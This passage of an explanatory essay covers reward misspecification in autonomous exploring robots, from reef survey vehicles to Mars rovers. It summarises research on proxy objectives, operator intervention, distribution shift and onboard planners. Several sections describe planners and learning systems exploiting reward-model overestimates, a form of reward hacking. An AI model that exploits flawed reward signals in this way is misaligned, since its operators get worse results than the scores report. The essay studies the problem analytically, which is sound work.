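Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the operator intervene at regular intervals of length $\delta$. Each time, the operator sees everything that has happened to the world so far and can send a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off.

Without further assumptions, this does not help. The robot might destroy a huge amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the operator can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from unlisted attributes only what it can use to raise listed ones. They also assume $U$ and $C$ are smooth, with $U$ concave and $C$ convex, which roughly means that returns diminish and marginal costs rise.

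The operator then has to choose which attributes to list. The choice depends on each attribute's sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the gain in the true objective per unit of resources spent on attribute $i$ in the current state. In the website example it equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start that is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to list the first pair. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the system.

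Theorem 3 covers the steps along the way. If the operator lists the $J$ most sensitive attributes, and these are strictly ahead of the rest, then there is a neighbourhood around the current state in which any efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true objective. Outside it, the operator may need a different list. Let $D$ be the radius of the neighbourhood and $\varepsilon$ the fastest rate at which the robot changes the world. Improvement is guaranteed as long as

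$$\varepsilon\,\delta < D.$$

Infrequent contact makes $\delta$ large, so the robot has to work more slowly to stay within the guarantee. On Sentry's six-hour schedule, it can safely change the world at only a sixth of the rate that hourly contact would allow. At any speed, it can't safely go further than $D$ on one list. A 24-hour dive with three exchanges allows four steps of up to $D$, one before the first exchange and one after each. A rover cut off for 18 days by a solar conjunction gets only one. Latency uses up part of this allowance, because the robot keeps following the old list until the new one arrives.

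The assumption that the operator sees the whole state is harder to satisfy than the speed limit. An operator with 90 pictures from an eight-hour dive may not notice that the robot has left the neighbourhood, and slowing the robot helps only if the extra time brings more pictures. The result is a good argument for regular contact, but its guarantee does not cover an operator who updates the list from a small sample.

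Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer an alternative that needs no contact. If the robot could keep every unlisted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. Combining this with regular updates that each list the most and least sensitive attributes would lead to the best possible state. But the robot would have to protect things nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to do reliably.

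### How many bits an objective takes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure the operator's instructions in bits. Let $r^*$ be the true reward function, which expresses the true objective. The operator puts what they can about it into a message $M$ of $k$ bits, and the robot builds its proxy $\hat r$ from that message alone. The mutual information $I(r^*; \hat r)$ is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true objective. Marklund and colleagues show that

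$$k \;\ge\; H(M) \;\ge\; I(M; \hat r) \;\ge\; I(r^*; \hat r).$$

$H(M)$ is the entropy of the message, the average number of bits of information it holds. It is at most $k$ for a message of $k$ binary digits. The proxy can't contain more information about the message than the message holds. Because the message is the proxy's only source of information about the true objective, the proxy can't contain more information about the objective than about the message.

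Ninety yes-or-no answers therefore carry at most 90 bits about what the operator wants, and fewer if the answers are predictable. If the operator finds one picture in twenty interesting and the robot picks pictures at random, each answer carries about 0.29 bits, and all ninety carry about 26.

Whether 90 answers are enough depends on how far each one generalises. Suppose the operator's interest in a scene depends only on which of 15 topics it belongs to, and each topic is equally likely to matter or not. The objective then amounts to 15 bits, and 15 well-chosen answers would specify it fully. With 200 such topics, 90 answers would leave more than half of the objective unspecified. If the operator had to judge each of the day's 28,800 pictures separately, 90 answers would cover only 90 of them.

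Marklund and colleagues go on to prove a minimum for how much a safe proxy has to contain:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to the operator's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case those of two biased coins. For each outcome, there is an average chance, over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. The largest of these averages is $p$.

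If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. When even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the operator has to supply at least 2.3 million bits. The operator doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to describe acceptable outcomes until the list probably includes one the agent can reach, which takes about $1/p$ entries. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system that maintains a company's software, one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the list might need millions or billions of them.

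The proof assumes that the reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of any other. An extended version groups outcomes that have the same reward, and $p$ is then the attainability of a group. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would help much in the software example, but it would help a great deal on the reef. Dives that produce mostly photographs of coral form a group that a robot can nearly always reach, so $p$ is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits.

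They make another assumption that matters more for a robot in contact with a ship:

$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$$

The symbol $\rho^*$ stands for the environment. The formula means that, once you know the true objective, the proxy gives you no further information about the environment. This fairly describes a goal that the operator fixed on deck without knowing the site. The assumption does not hold when the robot sends a query from the site, because it asks about something it has found there, and the reward model it learns from the answer also reflects what is on that reef.

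The limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer still holds, since it depends only on the answers. But the proof that the operator must supply millions of bits no longer applies. The operator doesn't have to prepare for outcomes that can't happen on this reef, and can use all ninety answers on what is there. Marklund and colleagues restrict their theory to objectives fixed at the start. They name queries as one way to lighten the operator's burden, but don't calculate by how much.

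The saving probably depends on which questions the robot sends. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) models feedback that is wrong in a fraction of situations. In this model, a limited number of queries cannot reliably distinguish two objectives that differ only in those situations, unless the learner can direct its queries to them.

### A survey robot is a weak optimiser

These results are about machines that can push an objective to its extreme. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot keeps increasing its proxy until it can go no higher. Marklund and colleagues' agent knows its environment and chooses the best available plan for its proxy. They argue that the danger comes from competence, because an untrained humanoid robot would probably just fall over, while an extremely capable one with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

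The simulated explorer that Jamieson and colleagues built is much closer to the first of these robots. It can move in 13 directions, in straight lines of the same length. A plan consists of five moves, so there are 371,293 possible plans. At each step the software samples 50 of them at random and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has an exploitable error, the software may never sample the plan that exploits it most.

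A robot like this can waste a dive, but it can't do much worse. The definition of catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' other 2026 paper helps to express the difference. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is what the operator would have if nobody deployed the machine. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the operator wants, as if all the benefits of past human effort had gone. A performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if

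$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

In the small grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase scores only slightly below the baseline. An eight-hour dive that produces only pictures of sand leaves the reef unchanged, so it stays at the baseline apart from the cost of the expedition. The theorems would matter more for a machine that could cut samples or work on a reef for months, because it would have many more ways to use up something nobody listed.

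Limited capability can also be an advantage. Marklund and colleagues prove this in their paper on consequentialist objectives with a formula that controls how hard an agent optimises:

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \;\propto\; P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan and $\hat f(\pi)$ is the reward the proxy predicts for it. $P_0$ is the uniform distribution over the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the objective. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and as $\lambda$ grows, it follows the proxy more strictly.

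In the earlier example, the planner scored the two routes at 3 and 2. With $\lambda = 0$ the robot picks each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$ it takes the higher-scoring route 73% of the time, and with $\lambda = 5$ more than 99% of the time. The proxy was wrong, because the lower-scoring route had five good images and the other had none. As $\lambda$ increases, the expected number of good images therefore falls from 2.5 to about 1.3, and then to almost zero.

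On average over many cases, though, a proxy with some truth in it will score the better plan higher. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that many bits, and some $\lambda$ above zero, for which the agent does better on average than the best uninformed plan. The only condition is that the starting plans sometimes differ in their true value. The result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", doesn't give the value of $\lambda$, and an operator who has to set it on deck does not yet know how wrong the proxy will be on this reef.

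## How does unrepresentative data produce a wrong reward model?

The proxy's error on a new reef depends largely on the pictures the operator used to build it. Pictures from elsewhere are probably unrepresentative, meaning their mix of situations differs from what the robot will encounter.

A robot can end up relying on a wrong reward model without anyone making an obvious mistake. The operator labels the old pictures, and a training procedure fits a reward model to them. The model scores well on a test with similar pictures, so the team loads it onto the robot. But the site is different, and the planner picks routes using predictions that are wrong there. The modem carries so few pictures that people on the ship may not notice.

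### A perfect score on the wrong reef

In a hypothetical case, an operator has 100 labelled pictures from last year's reef. Fifty show rough coral, labelled interesting, and fifty show smooth sand, labelled dull. Roughness separates the two groups perfectly, so the model learns that rough means interesting. It scores 100% on other pictures from the same reef.

This year's site looks like this:

| Seabed | Share of the site | Texture | Interesting to the operator? | Model's prediction |
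|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble | 70% | Rough | No | Interesting |
| Sand | 20% | Smooth | No | Dull |
| Coral | 5% | Rough | Yes | Interesting |
| Bacterial mat | 5% | Smooth | Yes | Dull |

The model is right only about the sand and the coral, which together make up 25% of the site. A coin toss would be right half the time, and a model that called everything dull would be right about 90% of the site. Only 1 in 15 of the places this model marks as interesting is actually interesting. It also misses the bacterial mat, which is half of what the operator would want to see.

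When a robot is choosing where to go, the model's ranking of rough and smooth ground matters more than its accuracy. This model ranks rough ground higher, but only one picture in 15 is interesting there, against one in five on smooth ground, where the mat is. On the eight-hour dive with 28,800 pictures, a robot that stayed on rough ground would bring back 1,920 interesting ones, and a robot that stayed on smooth ground would bring back 5,760. An even survey of the whole site would bring back 2,880, so the operator would have been better off without the reward model.

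The test gave no warning because its pictures, held back from the old reef, contained no rubble or mat. They could only show how well the model had learned that reef.

Classifiers that identify marine species make this kind of mistake. According to *How many labels do you need?* (2026), they rely on water colour and background texture instead of body shape or the arrangement of fins, and these shortcuts fail at new sites. Existing tools such as CoralNet need several thousand labelled points from a site to become acceptably accurate there, according to the same paper, but an operator who has never seen the site has no labelled points from it.

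### What more of the old data can fix

The invented reef example combines several faults that need different remedies. Collecting more pictures like the existing ones reliably fixes only the shortage of pictures.

Sometimes the new site has the same things as the old one in different proportions. If roughness separated coral from sand perfectly, this would do no harm. But suppose the roughness measurement is right only 90% of the time for each. In the old pictures, half of which show coral, a rough reading means coral with 90% probability. At a site with 5% coral and 95% sand, the probability is

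$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

More pictures from the old reef would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not move it towards 32%. The operator can correct the estimate with the same formula if they know roughly what the proportions are on the new reef. More old pictures do help if something rare on the old reef is common on the new one. If 2 old pictures in 100 showed rubble, 10,000 would include about 200, probably enough to learn that rubble is dull.

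The mix of things a rover photographs changes as it drives. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Mars Imagery Classification and Segmentation* (2022) found much more sand and less soil in later rover images than in earlier ones, and the objects also looked different. In *Mars Image Content Classification* (2021), Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on images from the Curiosity rover's first 948 Martian days. It was right on 99.6% of those images, 78.3% of images from the next 972 days and 74.5% of images from the 304 days after that. They suggest the changing mix as a possible cause. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the first drop is between images the classifier had trained on and images it hadn't, and the second could be chance, given samples of 300 and 600 images.

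The rubble and the mat are a harder problem because the old pictures contain neither, and more pictures of last year's reef would not include them either. Even things in a familiar category can look new. Wagstaff and colleagues also built a classifier for images taken from orbit, with a category called "spider" for pits with troughs radiating from them. The 42 spiders in the test images looked so unlike the earlier ones that human labellers had trouble recognising them as the same phenomenon. The classifier found about one of them, although its overall accuracy was 92.8%.

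To measure the effect of an unfamiliar site, Piccolo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing the Deep*, combined eight collections of underwater images, trained a fish detector on all but one, and tested it on the one left out. When they left out a set of blurry tropical reef scenes with few fish, the detector found 55% of the fish there, compared with 84% in validation images from the kinds of site it had trained on. Leaving out a seagrass site caused a smaller drop, from 85% to 70%.

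Piccolo and colleagues think the layout of the scene explains the detector's misses better than murky water does. The detector missed the most fish in frames that contained very few, where it had little context to go on. Its misses were less strongly related to murkiness or blur. If they are right, software that sharpens the pictures would solve only part of the problem.

A more varied training set doesn't guarantee equal performance across conditions either. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 80% of a mixed collection of 12,050 underwater images and scored it separately for different conditions. Its overall mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed animals and false alarms, was 0.868. It scored 0.900 against complex backgrounds but only 0.742 against simple ones, so the lower score is the better guide for an operator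 planning a survey of bare sand.

A missing feature is worse still, because new data can't fully make up for it either. Suppose the reward model receives only a roughness value for each picture. Even with thousands of labels from the new site, the most it could learn is that rough ground is interesting 1 time in 15 and smooth ground 1 time in 5. This would correct the ranking, but the model still couldn't tell mat from sand without another feature, such as colour.

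Jamieson and colleagues' method assumes that this problem does not arise. It requires two pictures to have similar semantic representations if and only if they look similar to a person. They also want each representation to contain few numbers, because a simple model typically needs more labels when it has more numbers to weigh, and the link allows few labels. A narrow link therefore gives the designer a reason to drop features before anyone knows which ones the site will require.

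Finally, the labels may have been made for a different purpose. The first set of labels for Curiosity's images had 24 categories, mostly parts of the rover. Wagstaff and colleagues explain that the rover's planners had asked for these, partly because its wheels were wearing out faster than expected, and that some of the labels already existed. Scientists later wanted to find layered rock and pale mineral veins, so they needed a new set. A reef team might similarly inherit "interesting" labels from an expedition that was looking for fish habitat. Adding more labels of that kind would only make the model better at predicting what the earlier expedition wanted.

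### When the operator is wrong about the place

In the cases so far, the operator judged soundly from faulty pictures. An operator can also have mistaken beliefs about the site itself. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start from the idea that people choose a reward function because they expect it to produce certain behaviour. They define three things: the task as the person believes it to be ($\mathcal{D}^H$); the task as the robot models it ($\mathcal{D}^R$), which they treat as correct; and the person's expectations ($\mathbb{E}^H$), such as "reach this state" or "never enter that one".

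A reward function is "human-sufficient" if, in $\mathcal{D}^H$, every plan the person thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations. It is misspecified if, in $\mathcal{D}^R$, at least one optimal plan breaks an expectation. By the paper's Theorem 1, for some combinations of $\mathcal{D}^H$, $\mathcal{D}^R$ and $\mathbb{E}^H$, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified, so no reward function is adequate in both models.

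The proof is an example with two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person mistakes each for the other. The person would therefore accept only a reward function that makes the robot press the switch they believe is safe, which is actually the unsafe one.

This result depends on what the robot is rewarded for. In this formulation, it is rewarded for taking an action in a state, and it can't act once it reaches an end state, so the reward can only favour one switch or the other. If the robot could be rewarded for reaching the safe end state, a single reward function would work in both models. The theorem shows that mistaken beliefs can rule out every adequate reward function, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

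On the invented reef, roughness has the same role as the switches. An operator who believes that rough ground is coral and smooth ground is bare sand would approve only a reward for rough ground, although smooth ground is three times as good. A reward for "coral or bacterial mat" would fit both the operator's beliefs and the actual site, but only if the robot could recognise them.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should try to recover the expectations behind the reward. Their algorithm works out which states the person may want the robot to reach or avoid, then asks about the ones that cause conflicts. They tested it on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. It asked about 1 to 14 questions on average and broke no expectations, while a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, broke roughly one to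 six. But their algorithm needs both $\mathcal{D}^H$ and $\mathcal{D}^R$ in advance, and nobody has an accurate $\mathcal{D}^R$ for an unexplored reef.

### Experiments with robots' reward models

The marine and Mars studies tested classifiers and detectors, which only recognise things. Recent robotics experiments have tested reward models themselves, mostly with robot arms on tabletops.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, gave several reward models five demonstrations of each of eight simulated tasks. They then changed one thing at a time, shifting the starting positions by 40 centimetres, turning the camera by 30 degrees, or altering the objects' colour and size. The reward should rise steadily during a successful attempt, so they measured its rank correlation with time, where 1 is perfect. For ReWiND, an existing model, the correlation fell from 0.89 to between 0.61 and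 0.67. The average difference between its rewards for successful and failed attempts shrank from 0.16 to 0.03 or 0.04.

They also had a real arm learn to open a box, using reward models from the original setup. After 30 minutes of learning with ReWiND's reward, the arm succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts when the box had moved by 5 centimetres in each direction, and in none when it had moved by 10. It succeeded twice with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and never with either of two new boxes. Their own system, FLORA, tracks how points on the objects move relative to one another, and with its reward the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts in every case. The arm also learned slowly with ReWiND's reward in the original setup, where it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts after 20 minutes and all 20 after 40. The short training time may therefore explain some of the low numbers, but it probably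 doesn't explain all three zeros.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail in a new setting. The first is that the model learns the wrong rule. If a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant to keep liquids away from electronics. The second is that the model learns a rule that is right for familiar objects but gives arbitrary scores to unfamiliar ones. "Rough means interesting" is an example of the first failure, and an arbitrary score for a sponge unlike anything in the old pictures would be an example of the second.

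Their method, GIFT, has a language model guess the person's intention and uses that guess to match new objects to familiar ones. They tested it in simulation with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often it correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. When the person wanted to pack art supplies, methods that compared appearance or wording confused a toothbrush and a broomstick with a paintbrush, and overlooked modelling clay. Mistaking rubble for coral is a similar error. However, GIFT's task was easier than a reef robot's, because it received descriptions of the objects and didn't have to recognise them in murky water.

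*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained with and without extra examples of failure. The models rated a robot's progress from 1 to 5. On recordings from one robot platform that was well represented in both training sets, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.81 with the extra examples and 0.80 without. Across the whole benchmark, which covers 14 types of robot, the errors were 0.85 with the extra examples and 1.45 without. A team that tested only on the familiar platform would have had no reason to prefer the model trained with the extra examples, even though it was much better overall.

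Language models show the same pattern. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports scores for two kinds of reward model on tests where random guessing would score about 0.5. One kind scored 0.98 on familiar data, 0.92 when the wording changed, and 0.56 in a new subject area. The other scored 0.97, 0.52 and 0.52 on the same three tests.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Robometer*, that a reward model can work in new settings. They trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. They then tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions, made with six kinds of robot or hand, three of which were absent from the training data. The correlation between reward and progress was 0.94, compared with 0.92 on familiar sources. So the fall Xu and colleagues measured isn't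 inevitable.

Varied data explains only part of the difference, because ReWiND reached only 0.51 when trained on the same million recordings. Robometer also starts from a large vision-language model already trained on a great many images and texts. Even Robometer was less good at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 matches chance. Without failed attempts in its training data, it scored 0.54, although its correlation with progress was just as high. A test that uses only successful attempts can therefore miss the errors that matter most when a robot has to choose between good and bad options.

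This would be hard to repeat for the reef, because nobody has a million labelled dives. Each of Robometer's recordings also comes with a written instruction that states the goal, and the operator of an exploring robot often can't write one.

### Why planning makes the errors worse

Liang and colleagues also used reward models to train a real robot arm. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

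A robot that optimises a reward model ends up where the scores are highest, so it encounters the model's overestimates more often than its other errors. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related effect in language models. As a system learns from a reward model, its answers drift away from the data the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable or easier to exploit.

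A planner can cause trouble even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose it compares 50 paths, the number Jamieson and colleagues' simulated robot samples at each step, and that all 50 are equally good. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner takes the path with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. On average, that error is

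$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le 50} \varepsilon_i\Big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 50\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{49}\,dx \approx 2.25,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. With 10 paths the average is about 1.54, and with 1,000 it is about 3.24. A more thorough search makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

If the paths are equally good, the robot loses no reward by choosing the one that looks best, and the operator is merely disappointed. The robot can lose reward when the paths differ. Suppose their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors. The best of the 50 is then 2.25 better than average, but the path that looks best is only about 1.59 better. The difference of 0.66 is the average regret, the reward lost by following the chosen plan instead of the best available one. The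 robot still does much better than if it had picked at random, so planning is worthwhile when the errors are independent.

On the invented reef, the model's errors aren't independent, because it overrates every patch of rubble in the same way. An average path with ten views crosses 7.5 rough spots and 2.5 smooth ones, so the model predicts 7.5 interesting pictures and the robot gets 1. On a path that is rough all the way, the model predicts 10 and the robot gets 0.67. If neighbouring views were unrelated, about 6% of paths would be entirely rough, and a sample of 50 paths would include at least one of them 94% of the time. The planner will therefore nearly always choose a path that is worse than average, and sampling more paths won't help.

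### What reaches the ship

Telemetry takes up half the link, so the operator gets about 90 photographs from the eight-hour dive. Whether they reveal the problem depends on which ones the robot sends. If it sends only its scores, the dive looks very successful, with 28,800 interesting pictures predicted and 1,920 actually taken.

If it sends the 90 pictures that the model rates highest, about 84 will show rubble and 6 will show coral. The operator will soon see that the model is wrong about rubble. But none of the pictures will show the bacterial mat, because the model rates it as dull. The operator can notice false alarms from these pictures, but not what the model has missed.

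Pictures chosen at random from an even survey would do better, since 90 of them would include four or five of the mat. But only three pictures arrive in each ten-minute contact window, and there is an 86% chance that none of them shows the mat. Random selection also doesn't help if the robot has been following the reward model, because it has stayed on the rough ground and has no pictures of the mat to send.

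Once the robot is recovered, the operator can look at all 28,800 pictures and correct how the model scores rubble, but this doesn't solve the problem with the mat because none of the pictures shows it. If the team trains next year's reward model on data from this dive, the mat will be missing from that model's training data too.

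## How far do goals fixed before departure carry a mission?

An operator who distrusts a learned reward model can leave it on the ship and give the robot simpler instructions. The most rigid instruction is a path, like the reef robot's lawnmower survey, which researchers still use as a baseline when they test more sophisticated methods. Other instructions leave more decisions to the robot.

| What the operator fixes | What the machine decides | Example |
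|---|---|---|
| A path | Almost nothing | Lawnmower survey |
| Waypoints and no-go areas | The route between waypoints | AutoNav on the Perseverance rover |
| A list of tasks with limits | When to do each task, and whether an optional one fits | On Board Planner on Perseverance |
| A description of the desired target | Which rock to measure | AEGIS on three Mars rovers |
| A model of expert knowledge, or a question | Where to go and which sensor to use | A test rover called Continuum |
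| Nothing about the site | Which places are interesting | A "curious" underwater robot |

Mars rovers routinely use waypoints, task lists and target descriptions. The evidence for expert models and curiosity comes from simulations and short field trials.

### Paths and self-driving

In April 2005 the Mars rover Opportunity drove into a ripple of soft, windblown sand that its team named Purgatory Dune, and took 39 Martian days to get out. The rover was following a preset drive and estimating its progress from how far its wheels had turned, so the wheels kept digging after the rover had stopped moving. During the escape, the wheels turned far enough to cover 192 metres before the rover moved one metre.

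An instruction to stop when slipping would have avoided much of this, and operators can write one in advance. Perseverance measures its actual movement by comparing successive camera pictures, a technique called visual odometry. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover has done this for more than 99% of the distance it has driven.

Perseverance also finds its own way between waypoints. Its AutoNav software photographs the ground while the rover is moving, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course around them. By 11 October 2026 the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, a record for any vehicle on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that AutoNav evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the first version on Spirit and Opportunity.

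The rover steered itself for somewhat less than that. Perseverance avoided obstacles on its own for 75% of the distance and followed a path from Earth for 23%, according to Maimone and colleagues' breakdown up to December 2025. The earlier, larger figure probably includes stretches where the software mapped the ground but the rover kept to the operators' path. The longest drive in one Martian day was 411.7 metres, and the rover steered itself for 403 of them.

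People still decide where the Perseverance rover is going. They mark areas it must avoid and set waypoints no more than 330 feet (about 100 metres) apart (Astronomy, *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*). But an AI model planned the route for drives in December 2025 (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance rover completes first AI planned drive on Mars*, 2026). *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the self-driving record is evidence about navigation and does not support any conclusion about a rock sample.

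Soft sand remains a problem because a stereo camera measures shape, and loose ground can have the same shape as firm ground. Spirit got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and never got out. People judging ground from pictures make the same mistake. When Perseverance began climbing out of Jezero Crater, its team expected an easy climb because the slope looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was much looser than expected, and several drives ended early.

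At Midtoya, the rover was heading for a patch of bedrock that interested the scientists, but its wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of around 20 degrees. Each metre of wheel rotation moved it less than six centimetres. The science team gave up on the bedrock and chose to explore other areas. Onboard software can detect the slip and stop the wheels, but it would need a measure of how much the scientists wanted that bedrock to decide whether another target would be an acceptable substitute.

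Safety rules can also stop fitting the terrain. Visual odometry needs visible features to track, and Perseverance crossed one 75-metre stretch with so few that the method failed 34 times, 42% of all its failures on the mission up to December 2025. The standard response to those failures stopped the rover on two drives. For the third, the operators switched that response off and required only one successful check every 20 metres. They knew the ground was firm and that the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. They could not have made that change during an 18-day solar conjunction.

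### A task list with a scheduler on board

Before October 2023, Perseverance's operators gave each activity a fixed time. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would last or how cold a motor would be, so they overestimated, and the rover often sat idle with energy to spare. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes On Board Planner, the software that took over the timing on 5 October 2023.

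The operators still write the plan. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) explains that they mark activities as mandatory or optional, say when each may run and which must finish before another starts, and set the lowest battery charge they will accept. The planner then schedules the activities one at a time. For each one, it predicts how power use and battery charge will change over the day, rules out start times that would break a limit, and picks one of the remaining times. It can't move the rover's contact windows with Earth.

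This is a greedy algorithm, meaning it settles each choice without looking ahead and never revises it. It is simple enough to run on a 133-megahertz processor, where a scheduling run takes six seconds on average. But the planner can miss a schedule that works. Suppose activity A needs an hour at any time between 10:00 and 12:00, and activity B needs an hour starting at exactly 10:00. If the planner places A first, at 10:00, it has no room for B, even though both would fit if it placed B first.

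Operators therefore have to know the order in which the planner will consider their activities. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warn that the planner can seem surprisingly "dumb" to people who expect it to minimise heating or time awake. They train users to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start at the earliest time the user has allowed, even if that wastes energy.

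Once the schedule is running, a second program handles small deviations. It starts the next eligible activity early if the rover is idle. If an activity isn't ready, the program waits, and drops the activity if the delay gets too long. The planner makes a new schedule after a bigger surprise, such as a drive that ends much earlier than predicted or a failed activity. It also makes a new one when the rover wakes up and about once an hour while the rover is awake.

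In the first year, this added nearly 800 metres of driving. According to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025), the rover had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the required ones. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a paper found the rover's science productivity increased by more than 10%.

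*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, written before the planner was deployed, forecast that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and days by up to 25% in campaigns of driving and arm work. The 10% measures something different, so it doesn't show that the forecast was too high. The gain looks real and moderate, but any figure for it depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done without the planner, because nobody can run the same Martian days twice.

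On Board Planner increases how much the rover gets done. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates scientific decisions, such as choosing an observation that would distinguish two hypotheses, from operational ones, such as keeping an instrument at the right temperature. On Board Planner makes operational decisions. Before the change, the engineers told the scientists that the software "just adjusts the time of activities" while the scientists control the content (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*).

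The new timing sometimes improves the science. One optional film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, which pleased one of the scientists. The planner had moved the film because time and power were available, and could just as easily have moved it to a worse hour within the window the scientists had allowed.

The planner was also controlling Perseverance when it drilled the sample called Sapphire Canyon, which contains possible signs of ancient life. Chien lists this among the discoveries made under the planner. The drilling is good evidence that the software can handle a complicated and important job, but the software had no part in deciding that the rock was worth drilling.

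Hazelrig and colleagues remark that their users already know what they want, and that the difficulty is getting them to state it. This is easier on Mars than on the reef. The 384 plans covered an average of 1.7 Martian days each, so the scientists could usually look at recent pictures before writing the next list. An underwater vehicle on a day-long dive has only one list, plus whatever the operator can send through the modem.

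Underwater vehicles have carried planners of this kind too. McGann, Py and colleagues at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California described one in *A Deliberative Architecture for AUV Control* (2008). Until then, most underwater vehicles had followed fixed sequences of commands. The software took goals and constraints, built a plan on board and repaired it as conditions changed. The team tested early versions in simulation and at sea.

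A vehicle can also use its readings to choose where to go next. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which two vehicles decided where to sample based on the chlorophyll they had measured. They caution that the experiment doesn't show that the resulting maps are unbiased. Vehicles that keep going where chlorophyll is high will have little data from where it is low.

### Describing the target in advance

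Scheduling and driving software can get a rover to a new place, but a list of targets fixed in advance can't include the specific rocks there. Curiosity's operators write each day's commands from the previous day's pictures. JPL's *Laser targeting AI yields more Mars science* explains that if those commands include a drive, the rover may arrive several hours before it can receive new ones. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) uses those hours to choose and measure rocks.

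AEGIS came out of an earlier JPL research system called OASIS, which combined rock analysis with a scheduler so that a rover could change its plans when it found something. OASIS could rank rocks by how well they matched a description, how unusual they were or how well they represented the area. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, engineers proposed AEGIS together with an onboard scheduler for Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but only AEGIS was approved. JPL says AEGIS was first used on Opportunity in 2010, entered routine use on Curiosity in May 2016 and was first used on Perseverance in May 2022.

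AEGIS works in five steps:

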